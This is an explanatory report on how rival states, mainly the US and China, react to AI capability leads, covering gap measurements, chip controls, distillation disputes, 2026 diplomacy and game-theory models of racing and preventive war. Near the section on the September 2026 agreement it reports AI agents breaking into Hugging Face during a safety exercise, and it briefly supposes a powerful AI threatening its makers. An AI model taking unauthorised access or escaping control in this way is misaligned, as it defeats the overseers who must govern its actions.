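# How rival states react to a unilateral gain in AI capability

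## What is a unilateral gain in AI capability, and how can rivals respond?

A unilateral gain in artificial intelligence (AI) capability is an AI capability that one state has and its rivals lack. The gain may be narrow, such as a system that finds software flaws faster than any other, or as broad as powerful AI, meaning AI that outperforms people at most or all cognitive tasks. Powerful AI is also called artificial general intelligence (AGI) or, at the highest levels of performance, superintelligence. The problem for international security is how other states react when they see such a gain or believe one is coming. Research on these reactions draws on older work on arms races, deterrence and bargaining between states, and mostly concerns the United States and China.

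A state can make a unilateral gain in AI capability by developing a system in its own laboratories, buying one from a company or taking the company over, or stealing one through espionage. Buying matters most at present because companies rather than governments build the leading American systems. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, a paper on how the United States could reassure its adversaries, Patell and Guest (2026) note that Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI have won military contracts with a ceiling of $200 million. They add that Washington could form closer ties with these companies later.

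A state that steals a rival's best model catches up with that rival, which still has the original, and pulls ahead of everyone else. The gain is therefore unilateral only relative to third countries. By contrast, a developer that releases an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, gives it to rivals too.

### From a short lead to a decisive advantage

Most leads in technology are modest and temporary. The leader has better tools for some months or years, and then the others catch up. A decisive strategic advantage is a hypothetical lead that would let a state get its way against all rivals, by any means of power, and keep that ability. Patell and Guest call the weapons and cyberattacks that might produce it speculative, and they note that the state would also have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation to a level it could bear. That would be very hard against a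 nuclear-armed rival, and several analysts doubt that AI could achieve it.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes "subnuclear dominance" from a "strategic monopoly". A state with subnuclear dominance could, for instance, use an AI-built cyberweapon to wreck a rival's power grid and other critical infrastructure, but the rival's nuclear missiles would still work. A strategic monopoly would remove the rival's nuclear deterrent as well. A rival could therefore have good reason to fear the leader well before the leader was close to a decisive strategic advantage.

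A modest lead can also alarm rivals because it could grow into a large one if better AI speeds up the work of building the next AI. Patell and Guest treat this compounding only as a possibility, but it means that a rival a few months behind has to guess whether the gap will widen.

### The gap between the United States and China

Evaluators usually express the gap as a lag. They take a leading Chinese model and find when American developers released one that performed about as well. The broadest measure is the *Epoch Capabilities Index*, in which the research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one scale. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers only cyberattack skills. *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and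 Innovation (CAISI), covers software engineering, science, mathematics and cyber. The newest figure is Epoch's, reported second-hand on 27 November by Ahmed (2026) in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

| Source | Models | What the tests cover | Lag behind US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Leading Chinese models since 2023 (newest listed: December 2025) | General capability, many benchmarks | 7 months on average, between 4 and 14 |
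| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | Nine benchmarks in five domains | About 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Overall capability; cyber | About 6 months overall; about 4 on cyber |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cyber only | 4 to 7 months |
| Ahmed, citing Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 against Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 | General capability | 6 to 7 months |

These figures mostly overlap, and six or seven months is a fair estimate of the general gap in late 2026. The "up to nine months" in the headline of Ahmed's article is an estimate of where Chinese developers may end up. The gap in cyber skill looks somewhat shorter, and AISI found that it had narrowed from the 6 to 10 months of most of 2025, but it varies by task. On short, separate exercises, DeepSeek V4 Pro matched an American model five months older. In a simulated attack on a company network, which requires a model to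 plan and carry out 32 steps in sequence, it did worse than an American model seven months older. AISI also warns that its result does not predict whether open-weight developers will match the unusually large jumps in cyber skill that two American models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models were four months behind the best closed ones. This figure compares models by how they are released, but it is easy to misread as a gap between countries because many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese.

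Press reports often give the gap as a difference in scores, and by that measure it is very small. Business Today (2026) quoted Stanford University's AI Index as finding that the gap had "effectively closed", with the top American model 2.7 per cent ahead in March. In October Bloomberg Intelligence put the difference at a record low of 3 per cent, after a new DeepSeek model did well on LiveBench, a public ranking. It had been about 15 per cent earlier in the year, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026).

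Scores and months can diverge this far because many tests have become too easy to separate the best models. In CAISI's evaluation of GLM-5.2, the Chinese model scored 98.6 per cent on one set of advanced high-school mathematics problems, and Mythos Preview scored 99.5. On PortBench, an unpublished test of rewriting a program in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7 and Mythos Preview 80.1. The unpublished test deserves more weight because developers cannot train on questions they have never seen.

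The lag in months is the better guide for studying how rivals react, because it gives an idea of how long a lead lasts. But evaluators can compare only the models they can access, so none of these figures cover systems that a government or company keeps to itself.

### Why perception counts

Governments act on what they believe about a rival's capability, and they have both underestimated and overestimated rivals in the past. The first Soviet atomic test, in 1949, surprised the US government. Some years later, American officials thought the Soviet Union had far more missiles than it did.

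How a rival reacts to a gain in AI capability depends mostly on three beliefs. According to Patell and Guest, an adversary may be unsure whether AI can bring a decisive strategic advantage, whether the United States is on course to get one, and whether the United States would want to use it to threaten a rival's survival as an independent state. A government that doubts any of these has less reason to do something drastic, but if it is sure of all three, it may act even if AI could never have provided such an advantage.

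Rivals can also misjudge who holds a capability. AlphaGo, the program that reached superhuman strength at the board game Go, was a research project of DeepMind, a London laboratory that Google owns. Patell and Guest quote a 2025 study by Xiao, which found that Chinese military researchers nevertheless linked DeepMind's abilities to American state power and saw private firms' capabilities as an extension of the state's. This is evidence of what military researchers wrote, not of what China's leaders decided. But if the view is common in Beijing, officials there may treat a breakthrough at a private company as a unilateral gain by the United States, whether or not the US government has access to it.

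Americans also jump to conclusions about China. On 16 July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI released its model Kimi K3. The next day David Sacks, a White House technology adviser, warned that the United States was in danger of losing the AI race, and pointed to the model's first place in one coding ranking. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) notes that he was arguing for light regulation at the time, so the alarm was useful to him. A week later the British and American institutes published their own tests in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average in the 32-step network attack, compared with step 28.5 for the best American models. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reports that the model also fell from third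 place in July to ninth by mid-September on a general ranking.

Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, argues that this is the normal pattern. Chinese models have stayed months behind on the broad measures, yet Americans keep hearing that China is catching up because the comparisons include factors that do little for frontier capability, such as electricity. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but a shortage of advanced chips holds its developers back, and more power does not fix that. Qian calls the American worry more a psychological problem than one of capability. That goes a little far, since AISI did measure a narrowing gap in cyber. Qian observes, more usefully, that nobody in Washington could say how large a lead would be enough. If no lead feels safe, better measurements alone will not ease the worry.

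### What a rival can do

A government that sees a rival pull ahead, or believes it does, has eight broad options.

- Accept the gap. In the first half of the twentieth century Britain gave up its place as the leading world power to the United States without a war between them.
- Race. The Soviet Union answered the American atomic bomb with a crash programme of its own.
- Copy or steal. On 8 September 2026 three US security agencies accused Chinese developers of extracting capabilities from American models by distillation, that is, by training one model on the answers of another.
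- Harden defences. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has urged organisations to improve their basic security and to use AI in their own defence. AISI's lag of four to seven months is roughly the time they have before today's best attack skills may be available without safeguards.
- Sabotage. The Stuxnet computer worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, destroyed centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme.
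- Attack. In 2007 Israeli aircraft bombed a suspected nuclear reactor in Syria.
- Seek allies. France and Russia, both wary of Germany, formed an alliance in the 1890s.
- Bargain. In 2015 Iran agreed to limit its nuclear programme in exchange for relief from sanctions.

The options combine. Soviet scientists raced while Soviet spies stole American bomb designs, and sanctions and sabotage came before the bargain with Iran.

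Some writers give a shorter list of responses to what they call the rival AI deployment problem. In this problem, a government has strong evidence, with a probability above 75 per cent, that a rival will be able to deploy advanced AI within two years. It can acquiesce, reach an agreement before the deployment, or threaten coercive action. Acquiescence means accepting the gap. Agreement is a form of bargaining that would settle when the rival may deploy its system and for what purposes. Coercion ranges from sanctions through clandestine operations, including espionage and sabotage, to military strikes.

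The shorter list has no separate entries for racing, hardening defences or seeking allies. Its assumptions partly explain this: a state that controls the system deploys it once and suddenly, and a rival knows how far the work has come. In that situation the rival has little time left to catch up, and new defences may come too late. The measured gap suggests that rivals have more time. A country six or seven months behind can expect to reach the leader's present level fairly soon by carrying on as before (although the leader will have moved ahead by then), which makes the less drastic options more valuable. The shorter list still describes the extreme case well. It also shows why sabotage and attack need separate entries, since a covert operation can stay deniable, unlike an air strike on a data centre.

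### Deterrence, assurance and preventive attack

Several of these options work through threats and promises. Deterrence means persuading a rival not to do something by convincing it that it would lose more than it would gain. Nuclear deterrence depends on second-strike capability, a state's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after being attacked. Hendrycks and colleagues propose a counterpart for AI, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which any state that bids for AI dominance can expect its rivals to sabotage the project.

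Deterrence requires both a threat and assurance, a promise not to harm a rival that holds back. A government that expects to be harmed whatever it does has no reason to hold back. With AI, both sides have to give this assurance. The leading state would have to convince its rivals that it will not exploit its advantage, and rivals that threaten sabotage would have to convince the leader that they will not sabotage its programme if it shows restraint.

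All such promises depend on credible commitment. A commitment is a pledge to do or not do something later, and it is credible if others believe the state will keep it. Game theorists set a stricter standard, under which others must believe this because keeping the pledge will be in the state's own interest when the time comes. AI makes credible commitment hard because the leading state would make its pledge now and have to keep it once it was much stronger. Costly signals, which require the sender to give something up, are one way to make a pledge more believable.

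If rivals do not believe the leader's assurances, they may consider a preventive attack, an attack made now to avoid being weaker later. A pre-emptive attack, by contrast, responds to an attack thought to be imminent. A state that falls behind in AI may not face an imminent attack, but it fears a future in which the leader can no longer be held to any bargain, which theorists call a commitment problem. Patell and Guest think that a government with this fear might even accept a risk of nuclear war. They also think that reassuring rivals is easier than it sounds, since rivals need only feel safe enough not to attack, and only for as long as they expect the leader's advantage to last.

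## How have the United States and China reacted to each other's AI gains?

Since 2016 the United States and China have reacted to each other's progress in AI mainly by racing, copying and restricting trade. They have also held formal talks, first in Geneva in May 2024 and more recently in September 2026. No public evidence shows that either has sabotaged or attacked the other's AI programme. The motives for these reactions are harder to establish than the dates, because governments seldom say which foreign advance led them to act.

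### China's 2017 plan after AlphaGo

AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, in March 2016. In May 2017 it beat Ke Jie, the top-ranked player, in Wuzhen, China. Two months later China's cabinet, the State Council, published its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. The Council wanted China to keep pace with the leading countries by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025 and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030.

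In the plan, the Council called AI a new focus of international competition and admitted that China was behind in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips. The government chose to race, evidently thinking that it could close this gap with money and time.

AlphaGo's victory over Lee Sedol probably raised the priority of a Chinese AI policy that was already taking shape, though this is an inference, if a reasonable one. Two professors who had advised the Chinese government told The New York Times in 2017 that Lee's defeat had made a deep impression on Chinese politicians. But Chinese ministries had issued a three-year AI plan in May 2016, only two months after the match, and had probably begun drafting it before the match. The Obama White House published its own AI strategy that October, which gave Beijing another reason to write one.

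### American chip controls and Chinese self-sufficiency

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department began to require licences, which it would normally refuse, for selling China the most advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them. This was the most important American measure, and it did not follow a Chinese breakthrough. The official aim was to keep the chips out of Chinese weapons and surveillance systems. Three weeks earlier Jake Sullivan, then the national security adviser, had given a broader reason when he said that a lead of a couple of generations was no longer enough, and that the United States had to "maintain as large of a lead as possible" in such technologies.

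The controls work because developers train large models on thousands of chips at once. The Commerce Department set limits on how fast a chip could compute and how fast it could exchange data with other chips. Nvidia, the main American designer of AI chips, then made versions for China that computed just as fast but exchanged data slowly enough to comply. The department closed this gap a year later. By then Chinese companies had bought many of these chips, and the developer DeepSeek used about 2,000 of them to train its V3 model.

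In December 2022 China responded to the American chip restrictions by filing a complaint at the World Trade Organization. In May 2023 it also barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying chips from Micron, an American memory maker, and from August it required licences to export gallium and germanium, two metals used in chipmaking. China officially justified the metal controls on national security grounds, so their role as retaliation is inferred from the timing. Also in August 2023, Huawei, China's leading maker of telecoms equipment, began selling a phone with a Chinese-made chip of a generation that the American rules were meant to stop Chinese factories from making.

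China was seeking self-sufficiency in chips before the American controls, and had set up a large national chip fund in 2014. The controls gave Chinese companies, which had preferred Nvidia's products, a commercial reason to support that goal. Anews' *China warns against tech iron curtain of export controls* (2026) reports that Alibaba and Tencent, two of China's largest technology companies, recently told investors that Chinese laboratories would have to rely more on domestic chips. Alibaba was training its next Qwen model on its own chips, and DeepSeek was reportedly using Huawei's.

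The quality of these chips is less certain. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that Chinese companies had ordered few of Nvidia's H200s, the best chips they can buy under licence, because China was trying to build its own industry. He called that industry "probably many years behind", according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Bessent was defending American policy at the time, but the reliance on older or domestic chips fits Chinese models' lag of six or seven months.

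The United States has kept closing gaps in its controls on advanced chips. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department restricted remote access to the chips, which Chinese companies had been renting in data centres in third countries. The restrictions have reportedly slowed work on some Chinese models. Smuggling is another gap, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Congress on 3 December that he believed it was happening.

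China's government regards American controls on chips and overseas computing power as an attempt to suppress Chinese AI. 蕭's *商務部：美「商業風險提示」顛倒黑白 對中國法規污蔑抹黑* quotes a commerce ministry spokesperson who said so on 1 December and called China's own trade laws defensive. Three days later, the foreign ministry warned of a "technological iron curtain". American officials also describe their controls as protection, and each government sees the other's restrictions as a threat.

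### The American response to DeepSeek

DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025. R1 performed about as well as o1, a model that OpenAI had first shown four months earlier, but it did not put China ahead. DeepSeek had also reported that the final training run of V3, the model on which it built R1, cost only $5.6 million. That figure left out earlier experiments, staff and chip purchases. On 27 January Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value because investors feared that developers would need fewer chips than expected.

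President Trump called DeepSeek's model a "wake-up call" for American industry on the same day. Within about two weeks, the US Navy told its personnel not to use DeepSeek's products, and Texas banned them from state devices. These restrictions addressed the risk of sending data to China but not the shrinking US lead in AI.

In April 2025 the government took a stronger measure, requiring a licence for the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier controls. Many observers took this as a response to DeepSeek. That connection is plausible but inferred, because the government told Nvidia its concern was that the chips might end up in Chinese supercomputers. In July Washington agreed to let H20 sales resume, and in December it approved sales of the more powerful H200.

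This reversal reflects a disagreement over what DeepSeek had shown. Critics of the controls saw R1 as proof that Chinese engineers could get around them, and Nvidia argued that selling chips would at least keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. Supporters pointed out that DeepSeek had trained on chips bought before the rules were tightened. They could also quote DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, who said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. Liang had little reason to praise American policy, so his remark is good evidence that the controls hurt, but it does not show that they hurt enough to justify their drawbacks.

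The Trump administration continued to describe AI as a race in its July 2025 AI Action Plan, whose full title begins with "Winning the Race". The plan recommended support for American open-weight models, the field in which DeepSeek had done so well. By then, the United States was competing with China by promoting openly released models as well as by withholding technology.

### Distillation and the length of a lead

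After DeepSeek released R1, OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had used distillation. In distillation, a developer collects a strong model's answers to many questions and trains a weaker model to produce similar ones. The weaker model picks up methods that the strong model's developer had to find through long and expensive training. Companies routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones, but this dispute is about distilling a competitor's model against the competitor's terms of use.

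For their paper on R1, DeepSeek's researchers compared distillation with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries problems and is rewarded for correct answers. An Alibaba model with 32 billion parameters solved 47 per cent of the problems on a mathematics competition for American high-school students after reinforcement learning. It solved 73 per cent when the researchers instead trained it on about 800,000 examples produced with the help of R1. Distillation therefore helps a follower to catch up, but the researchers wrote that going beyond the best existing models would probably still take stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

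DeepSeek was distilling its own model in this experiment and could see all of R1's reasoning. An outsider distilling an American model usually sees less of the reasoning, because American companies hide much of it from users, and also needs access to a great many answers. Anthropic said in February 2026 that DeepSeek, Moonshot and a third Chinese company, MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. These are Anthropic's own figures, and it has a commercial interest in restricting its competitors. The accusation by three US security agencies in September 2026 gave the charge official backing. Beijing denies it. Even if the accusation is right, it concerns companies' conduct and would not by itself prove that the Chinese government ordered the copying.

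A simple example shows what copying does to a lead. Suppose that a Chinese developer would need twelve months to match a new American model on its own, and that distillation saves it five. The American lead then lasts seven months instead of twelve, although the American developer has paid the full cost of the research. (The numbers are hypothetical, as nobody has measured how much of the actual lag distillation removes.)

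The leader can protect itself by keeping its best model from the public. Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to Mythos Preview, mainly because of the model's cyber capabilities. Restricting access makes a model harder to copy, but rivals then have to guess what it can do. This may lengthen the leader's lead, but it may also make rivals more nervous.

### China's response to Mythos Preview and later American models

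Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 gave the United States a clear lead in cyber capabilities in April 2026. This posed a more direct security problem for China's government than a better chatbot would have, because a model that finds software flaws can help an attacker break into Chinese networks. Public sources don't show how Chinese leaders judged the danger, and no single Chinese measure can be confidently tied to Mythos Preview.

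Chinese developers closed part of the gap within months. GLM-5.2, released in June, was about four months behind in cyber capability in the US government's tests, and Kimi K3 followed in July. Their developers were probably working on both models before April, so these releases are better evidence of an existing race than of a reaction to Mythos Preview.

The Chinese government itself acted later. Anews reported on 4 December that Beijing had proposed export controls on Chinese AI tools that can be used for hacking and that were trained on sensitive data. The controls would keep some Chinese capabilities at home, much as Washington does with chips. They might also reduce the risk that criminals or foreign governments use Chinese tools, so the proposal is not necessarily a response to the United States.

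American officials see the same technology as a reason to compete. Bessent argued in November that American laboratories had to stay ahead because their lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which attackers were reportedly already using. UDN's *美中爭奪AI霸權仍達共識 川習同意重大軍事決策須有人類把關* reported his remarks. If Chinese officials reason in the same way about American models, progress in cyber skills by either country gives both a reason to race.

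### The September 2026 agreement

American and Chinese officials first held formal talks on AI risks in Geneva in May 2024 and returned to the subject in September 2026. On September 20, Bessent met Chinese officials in New York and proposed a system for the two countries to warn each other about AI incidents. Export controls were not on the agenda, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry later called the talks the first AI dialogue held within the two countries' trade consultations. Trump and Xi Jinping, China's president, met in Washington a few days later and endorsed the plan.

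The White House published its account on 25 September, and the State Council followed a day later. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. Both accounts describe a dialogue about risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents. The White House called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, and said the next exchange would take place "by November", while the State Council called it the "AI Dialogue" and said "in November". The White House also said the two leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", but the State Council did not use it in its account.

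The leaders differed more in what they wanted from the talks. Before the summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that this was China's position too. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports that Xi said AI must always remain under human control. A few days later, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said China was willing to keep talking to Washington but wanted the United Nations to be the main forum for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

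The United States proposed the incident system, and recent accidents are a simpler explanation for the agreement than a Chinese reaction to the American lead in cyber. In July, nearly 700 AI agents built on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, during a safety exercise. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo says that an agent gaining unauthorised access to systems in either country would be a likely reason to use the channel.

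Triolo also says that for the channel to work, each government would first have to make its companies report serious incidents. Otherwise, a government might learn of an accident too late to warn anyone. The two sides would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one warns the other, and they would need technical staff to handle the messages.

Contact continued in November alongside new disputes. On November 10, Bessent said he also expected the two sides to share good practice in testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The restrictions on remote access to chips came six days later. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, and Xi repeated his call for coordination on AI safety, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts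 to steer China-US relations* (2026).

After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent announced that the two presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision made by AI. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that the Chinese foreign ministry mentioned human control of AI but no specific limits on military systems. Xi and President Biden agreed in 2024 that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, so a broader military rule would be new. Neither government has explained how the rule would work or how anyone would check compliance.

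The United States and China had confirmed 27 November for their next AI dialogue, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. In early December, it was still unclear whether the meeting had taken place. The two presidents discussed AI at their Shenzhen summit, which was separate from the dialogue.

### Why both sides might race when neither wants to

Game theory offers one explanation for why talks have not slowed the competition. In the table below, each country can either restrain its AI programme or race. The numbers are illustrative, and a higher number means a better result for that country.

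| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States restrains | US 3, China 3 | US 0, China 4 |
| United States races | US 4, China 0 | US 1, China 1 |

If China holds back, the United States gets a payoff of 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If China races, the United States gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. The United States therefore does better by racing whatever China does, and the same is true for China. In this prisoner's dilemma, both race and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both held back. Promising to hold back does not solve the problem, because each side would gain by breaking its promise.

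*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a study for the American research organisation RAND, models the competition between the United States and China as a game. In the initial version, cooperation produces the most economic growth, but the stable result is mutual sabotage. The competition intensifies when Root adds "wonder weapons" that an AI breakthrough might make possible, and again when he adds pre-emptive strikes.

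Root also finds that repeating the game makes the competition worse. This is unexpected, because repetition often helps rivals cooperate by making them fear later punishment for cheating. One possible reason is that a breakthrough could end the contest before a cheater is punished. However, Root finds conditions for cooperation once he includes dangers that build up over time and threaten both countries, such as the misuse of AI or its spread to others.

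Whether a shared danger stops a race is disputed. Tan (2026) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that it may do nothing to restrain countries once the race has begun. In a simplified version of his argument, a country that races has a chance *p* of winning a prize worth *V*, and there is a chance *q* of a catastrophe in which every country loses *D*. Racing is then worth *pV − qD*. A country that waits while its rival races wins nothing but still faces the catastrophe, so waiting is worth *−qD*. The difference is *pV*, which doesn't depend on *D*, so racing looks better however terrible the catastrophe would be.

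This result assumes that one country's restraint leaves the chance of catastrophe unchanged. If waiting gave the rival time to be more careful, *q* would fall and a large *D* would again be a reason to wait. Tan also describes a 2025 study of the choice before a race starts, in which Abraham, Kavner and Moon find that mutual restraint can be stable if the expected harm from losing control of AI is greater than the advantage of being first. Together, the two models suggest that an agreement is easier to reach early.

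### The case against racing

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept the assumptions behind the race to superintelligence but argue that they are reasons not to race. Racing makes sense only if the winner gains a decisive military advantage, which would require a jump in capability sudden and large enough to overcome even a rival's nuclear deterrent. If progress were gradual, other states could keep up and coming second would not be a disaster.

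But a prize of that size makes the race far more dangerous. A rival that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent has reason to risk war to stop the project. An AI system that could defeat a superpower's armed forces could also threaten its own makers if they lost control of it, and a sudden jump in capability would leave them little time to learn how to control it. Even if they kept control, the few people in charge would have enormous power at home, which Katzke and Futerman think would probably be incompatible with democracy.

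In the table, these dangers lower the value of racing against a rival that holds back. If that value falls from 4 to 2, a state does better to hold back too, which is worth 3, but racing is still the best reply to a rival that races. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma, in which states race only if they expect others to. A reliable way to check that nobody is racing could then be enough to keep both sides from starting.

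Katzke and Futerman's argument is persuasive against a deliberate rush to build superintelligence, but it applies less well to what the United States and China have done so far. They distinguish such a rush from the pursuit of a general technological advantage, and chip controls belong mostly to the latter. They also expect a superintelligence project to be easy to tell apart from civilian AI, which would make an agreement easier to verify. That distinction may be less clear than they expect, since commercial companies built the 2026 models with the strongest known cyber skills.

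Katzke and Futerman think a state could race without a serious risk of war if its rivals don't understand what is at stake, if it keeps the project secret, or if its rivals believe they can still win. China's government clearly takes AI seriously, and a project of this size would be hard to hide, so peace during a race would depend mostly on China believing it can catch up. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks China is close enough to believe this, and that the narrow gap makes cooperation harder. Chip controls that widen the gap could weaken that belief, giving China less reason to keep racing instead of turning to force.

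## Why might a rival attack rather than fall behind?

A state that sees a rival pulling ahead may attack because it expects a worse deal later and cannot trust the rival to keep a promise to be generous. Political scientists have developed this explanation with simple bargaining models. Nuclear history offers a partial test, though there the attacker has usually been the state that was ahead and feared losing its lead.

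### Why war is a puzzle

War destroys things that both sides value, so two rational governments should be able to find a deal that both prefer to fighting. Fearon (1995) argued in *Rationalist Explanations for War* that explaining a war requires showing what stopped them. Suppose two states dispute something worth 100, each has an even chance of winning a war over it, and each would lose 10 by fighting, whoever wins. Fighting is then worth 40 to each state on average, so both would prefer any split that gives each of them more than 40. The range of possible deals narrows as the prize becomes more valuable relative to the losses from war, but it doesn't disappear as long as both sides expect some loss from fighting.

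Fearon gave two main reasons why governments might still fail to reach such a deal. First, each government knows its own strength and resolve better than its rival does and has a reason to exaggerate them. Second, at least one side may later gain by breaking the deal, which is known as the commitment problem.

Fearon also allowed that some prizes might be impossible to divide. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, replied that two states could settle even an indivisible dispute by lottery, with the odds set to match their chances in a war, and avoid the destruction of fighting. But the loser of the lottery could still go to war, so the obstacle is again a problem of commitment.

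### How a shift in power destroys the deal

In a simple example, two states compete for a stake that is worth 1 a year, forever, to whichever state holds it. Both value next year's benefits at 0.9 of this year's (a discount factor of 0.9), so the whole stake is worth 10 today. A war does one-time damage of 1 to the declining state, and the winner keeps the stake permanently.

If the declining state would win half the stake by fighting now, war is worth 0.5/0.1 − 1 = 4 to it. The rising state can hand over at most the whole stake this year, which is worth 1. From next year the rising state will be stronger, and it will concede only what the declining state could get by fighting then.

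- If the declining state's share will fall to 0.45, a later war would be worth 4.5 − 1 = 3.5 to it. Peace is worth up to 1 + 0.9 × 3.5 = 4.15, which is more than 4, so a deal holds.
- If its share will fall to 0.1, a later war would be worth 1 − 1 = 0. Peace is worth at most 1, and no deal can prevent war.

The break-even share is about 0.43. In general, the declining state attacks if *δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²*, where *δ* is the discount factor, *c* is the declining state's cost of war, and *p₁* and *p₂* are the rising state's chances of winning now and later. The rising state would promise to stay generous, because it also wants to avoid a war. But once it is stronger, it will do better by demanding more, and both governments know this in advance.

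This is Fearon's version of the problem. It assumes that the rising state makes the demands, that both governments foresee a single shift of known size, and that neither misjudges the other's strength or intentions. It also assumes that both are risk-neutral, meaning that they value a 50% chance of winning the whole stake the same as getting half of it for certain.

War can therefore break out between governments that understand each other perfectly. The declining state may fight to avoid the peace terms it would later have to accept, even if it doesn't expect its rival to attack. This makes the leader's task harder than Patell and Guest's three beliefs suggest. Even if a leading state persuaded its rivals that it didn't want to threaten their survival, they might still fear the terms it would set on trade, territory or technology.

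### When a deal survives

The result depends heavily on which state has more bargaining power. In Fearon's version, the rising state leaves the declining one no better off than war would. Powell's general condition for a breakdown is based on how much the rising state could credibly give up if it kept only what it could win by fighting. If war reduces each side's payoff by 1, using Powell's condition lowers the break-even share in the example from 0.43 to about 0.23. A fall from 0.5 to 0.3 would then cause a war on Fearon's terms but not on Powell's, while a fall to 0.1 would cause one on either.

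How much the cost of war matters also depends on bargaining power. If war cost each side 2 instead of 1, the break-even share in Fearon's version would fall only from 0.43 to 0.42. The declining state would have more reason to avoid war now, but the rising state could exploit that reluctance later. In the generous version, the break-even share would fall from 0.23 to 0.02, so the declining state would accept almost any decline rather than attack.

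Powell's main finding is that deals fail when shifts in power are both large and rapid. Suppose the declining state's share falls from 0.5 to 0.1 over ten years, by 0.04 a year, instead of all at once. Even in Fearon's version, the rising state can then keep the peace by conceding 0.76 of the stake in the first year and a little less each year, down to 0.40 in the tenth. The declining state ends up with nothing, but it would not have done better by fighting in any of those years.

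A steady lag of six or seven months in AI hardly shifts power in this sense, but a leap that turned a lead of months into a lasting military advantage would.

A rising state can also protect itself by giving away some of its new strength. Fearon points to the old European practice of compensation, in which a state that gained territory let its rivals make gains of their own so that they had less reason to attack. But a concession can itself shift power. In 1939 Stalin wanted Finland to cede a few small islands for the defence of Leningrad. Finland refused, partly because it expected him to use them to press for more, and the Soviet Union invaded. Similarly, a government that sells advanced AI chips to ease a rival's fears also helps that rival build the next generation of AI.

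States have sometimes risked or started wars rather than fall behind. German leaders accepted a serious risk of war in 1914 partly because Russia's army was growing, although Fearon thinks they hoped Russia would back down and that the preventive motive alone did not cause the war. Japan's attack on the United States in December 1941 is a clearer case. The Americans had cut off Japan's oil that summer and were building a fleet Japan could not match.

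American chip controls are less severe than the oil embargo on Japan. They slow China's AI developers, whereas the embargo would have left Japan's navy without fuel within a year or two. Germany and Japan also did not face nuclear retaliation.

### Hidden programmes

Fearon's version assumes that both sides can see the shift coming. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) examines a state that chooses to build up its power and may be able to hide it. If the rival can see everything, peace prevails, because a state won't start a programme that it knows would provoke an attack. If the state can hide the work, it may be tempted to finish in secret and present its rival with the completed result. The rival knows this and may therefore attack on suspicion, without conclusive evidence that any programme exists.

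Even a modest suspicion that a rival has a secret programme can make attacking the better choice. Suppose, using the earlier numbers, that the declining state's share will fall to 0.1 if its rival has such a programme and stay at 0.5 if it doesn't. Peace is then worth at most 1 if there is a programme, as before, and at most 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6 if there isn't. War now is worth 4, so the state does better to attack if it puts the chance of a secret programme above one in six. This calculation leaves out the rival's own choice of whether to build, which Debs and Monteiro include. The American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003 fits the pattern, since Iraq's nuclear weapons programme turned out to have ended years before.

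AI is likely to be harder to observe than a nuclear programme in one important respect, because satellites can find a large data centre but can't show what the models inside it can do. Inspections that could show this would reduce the danger of an attack, as openness does in Debs and Monteiro's model.

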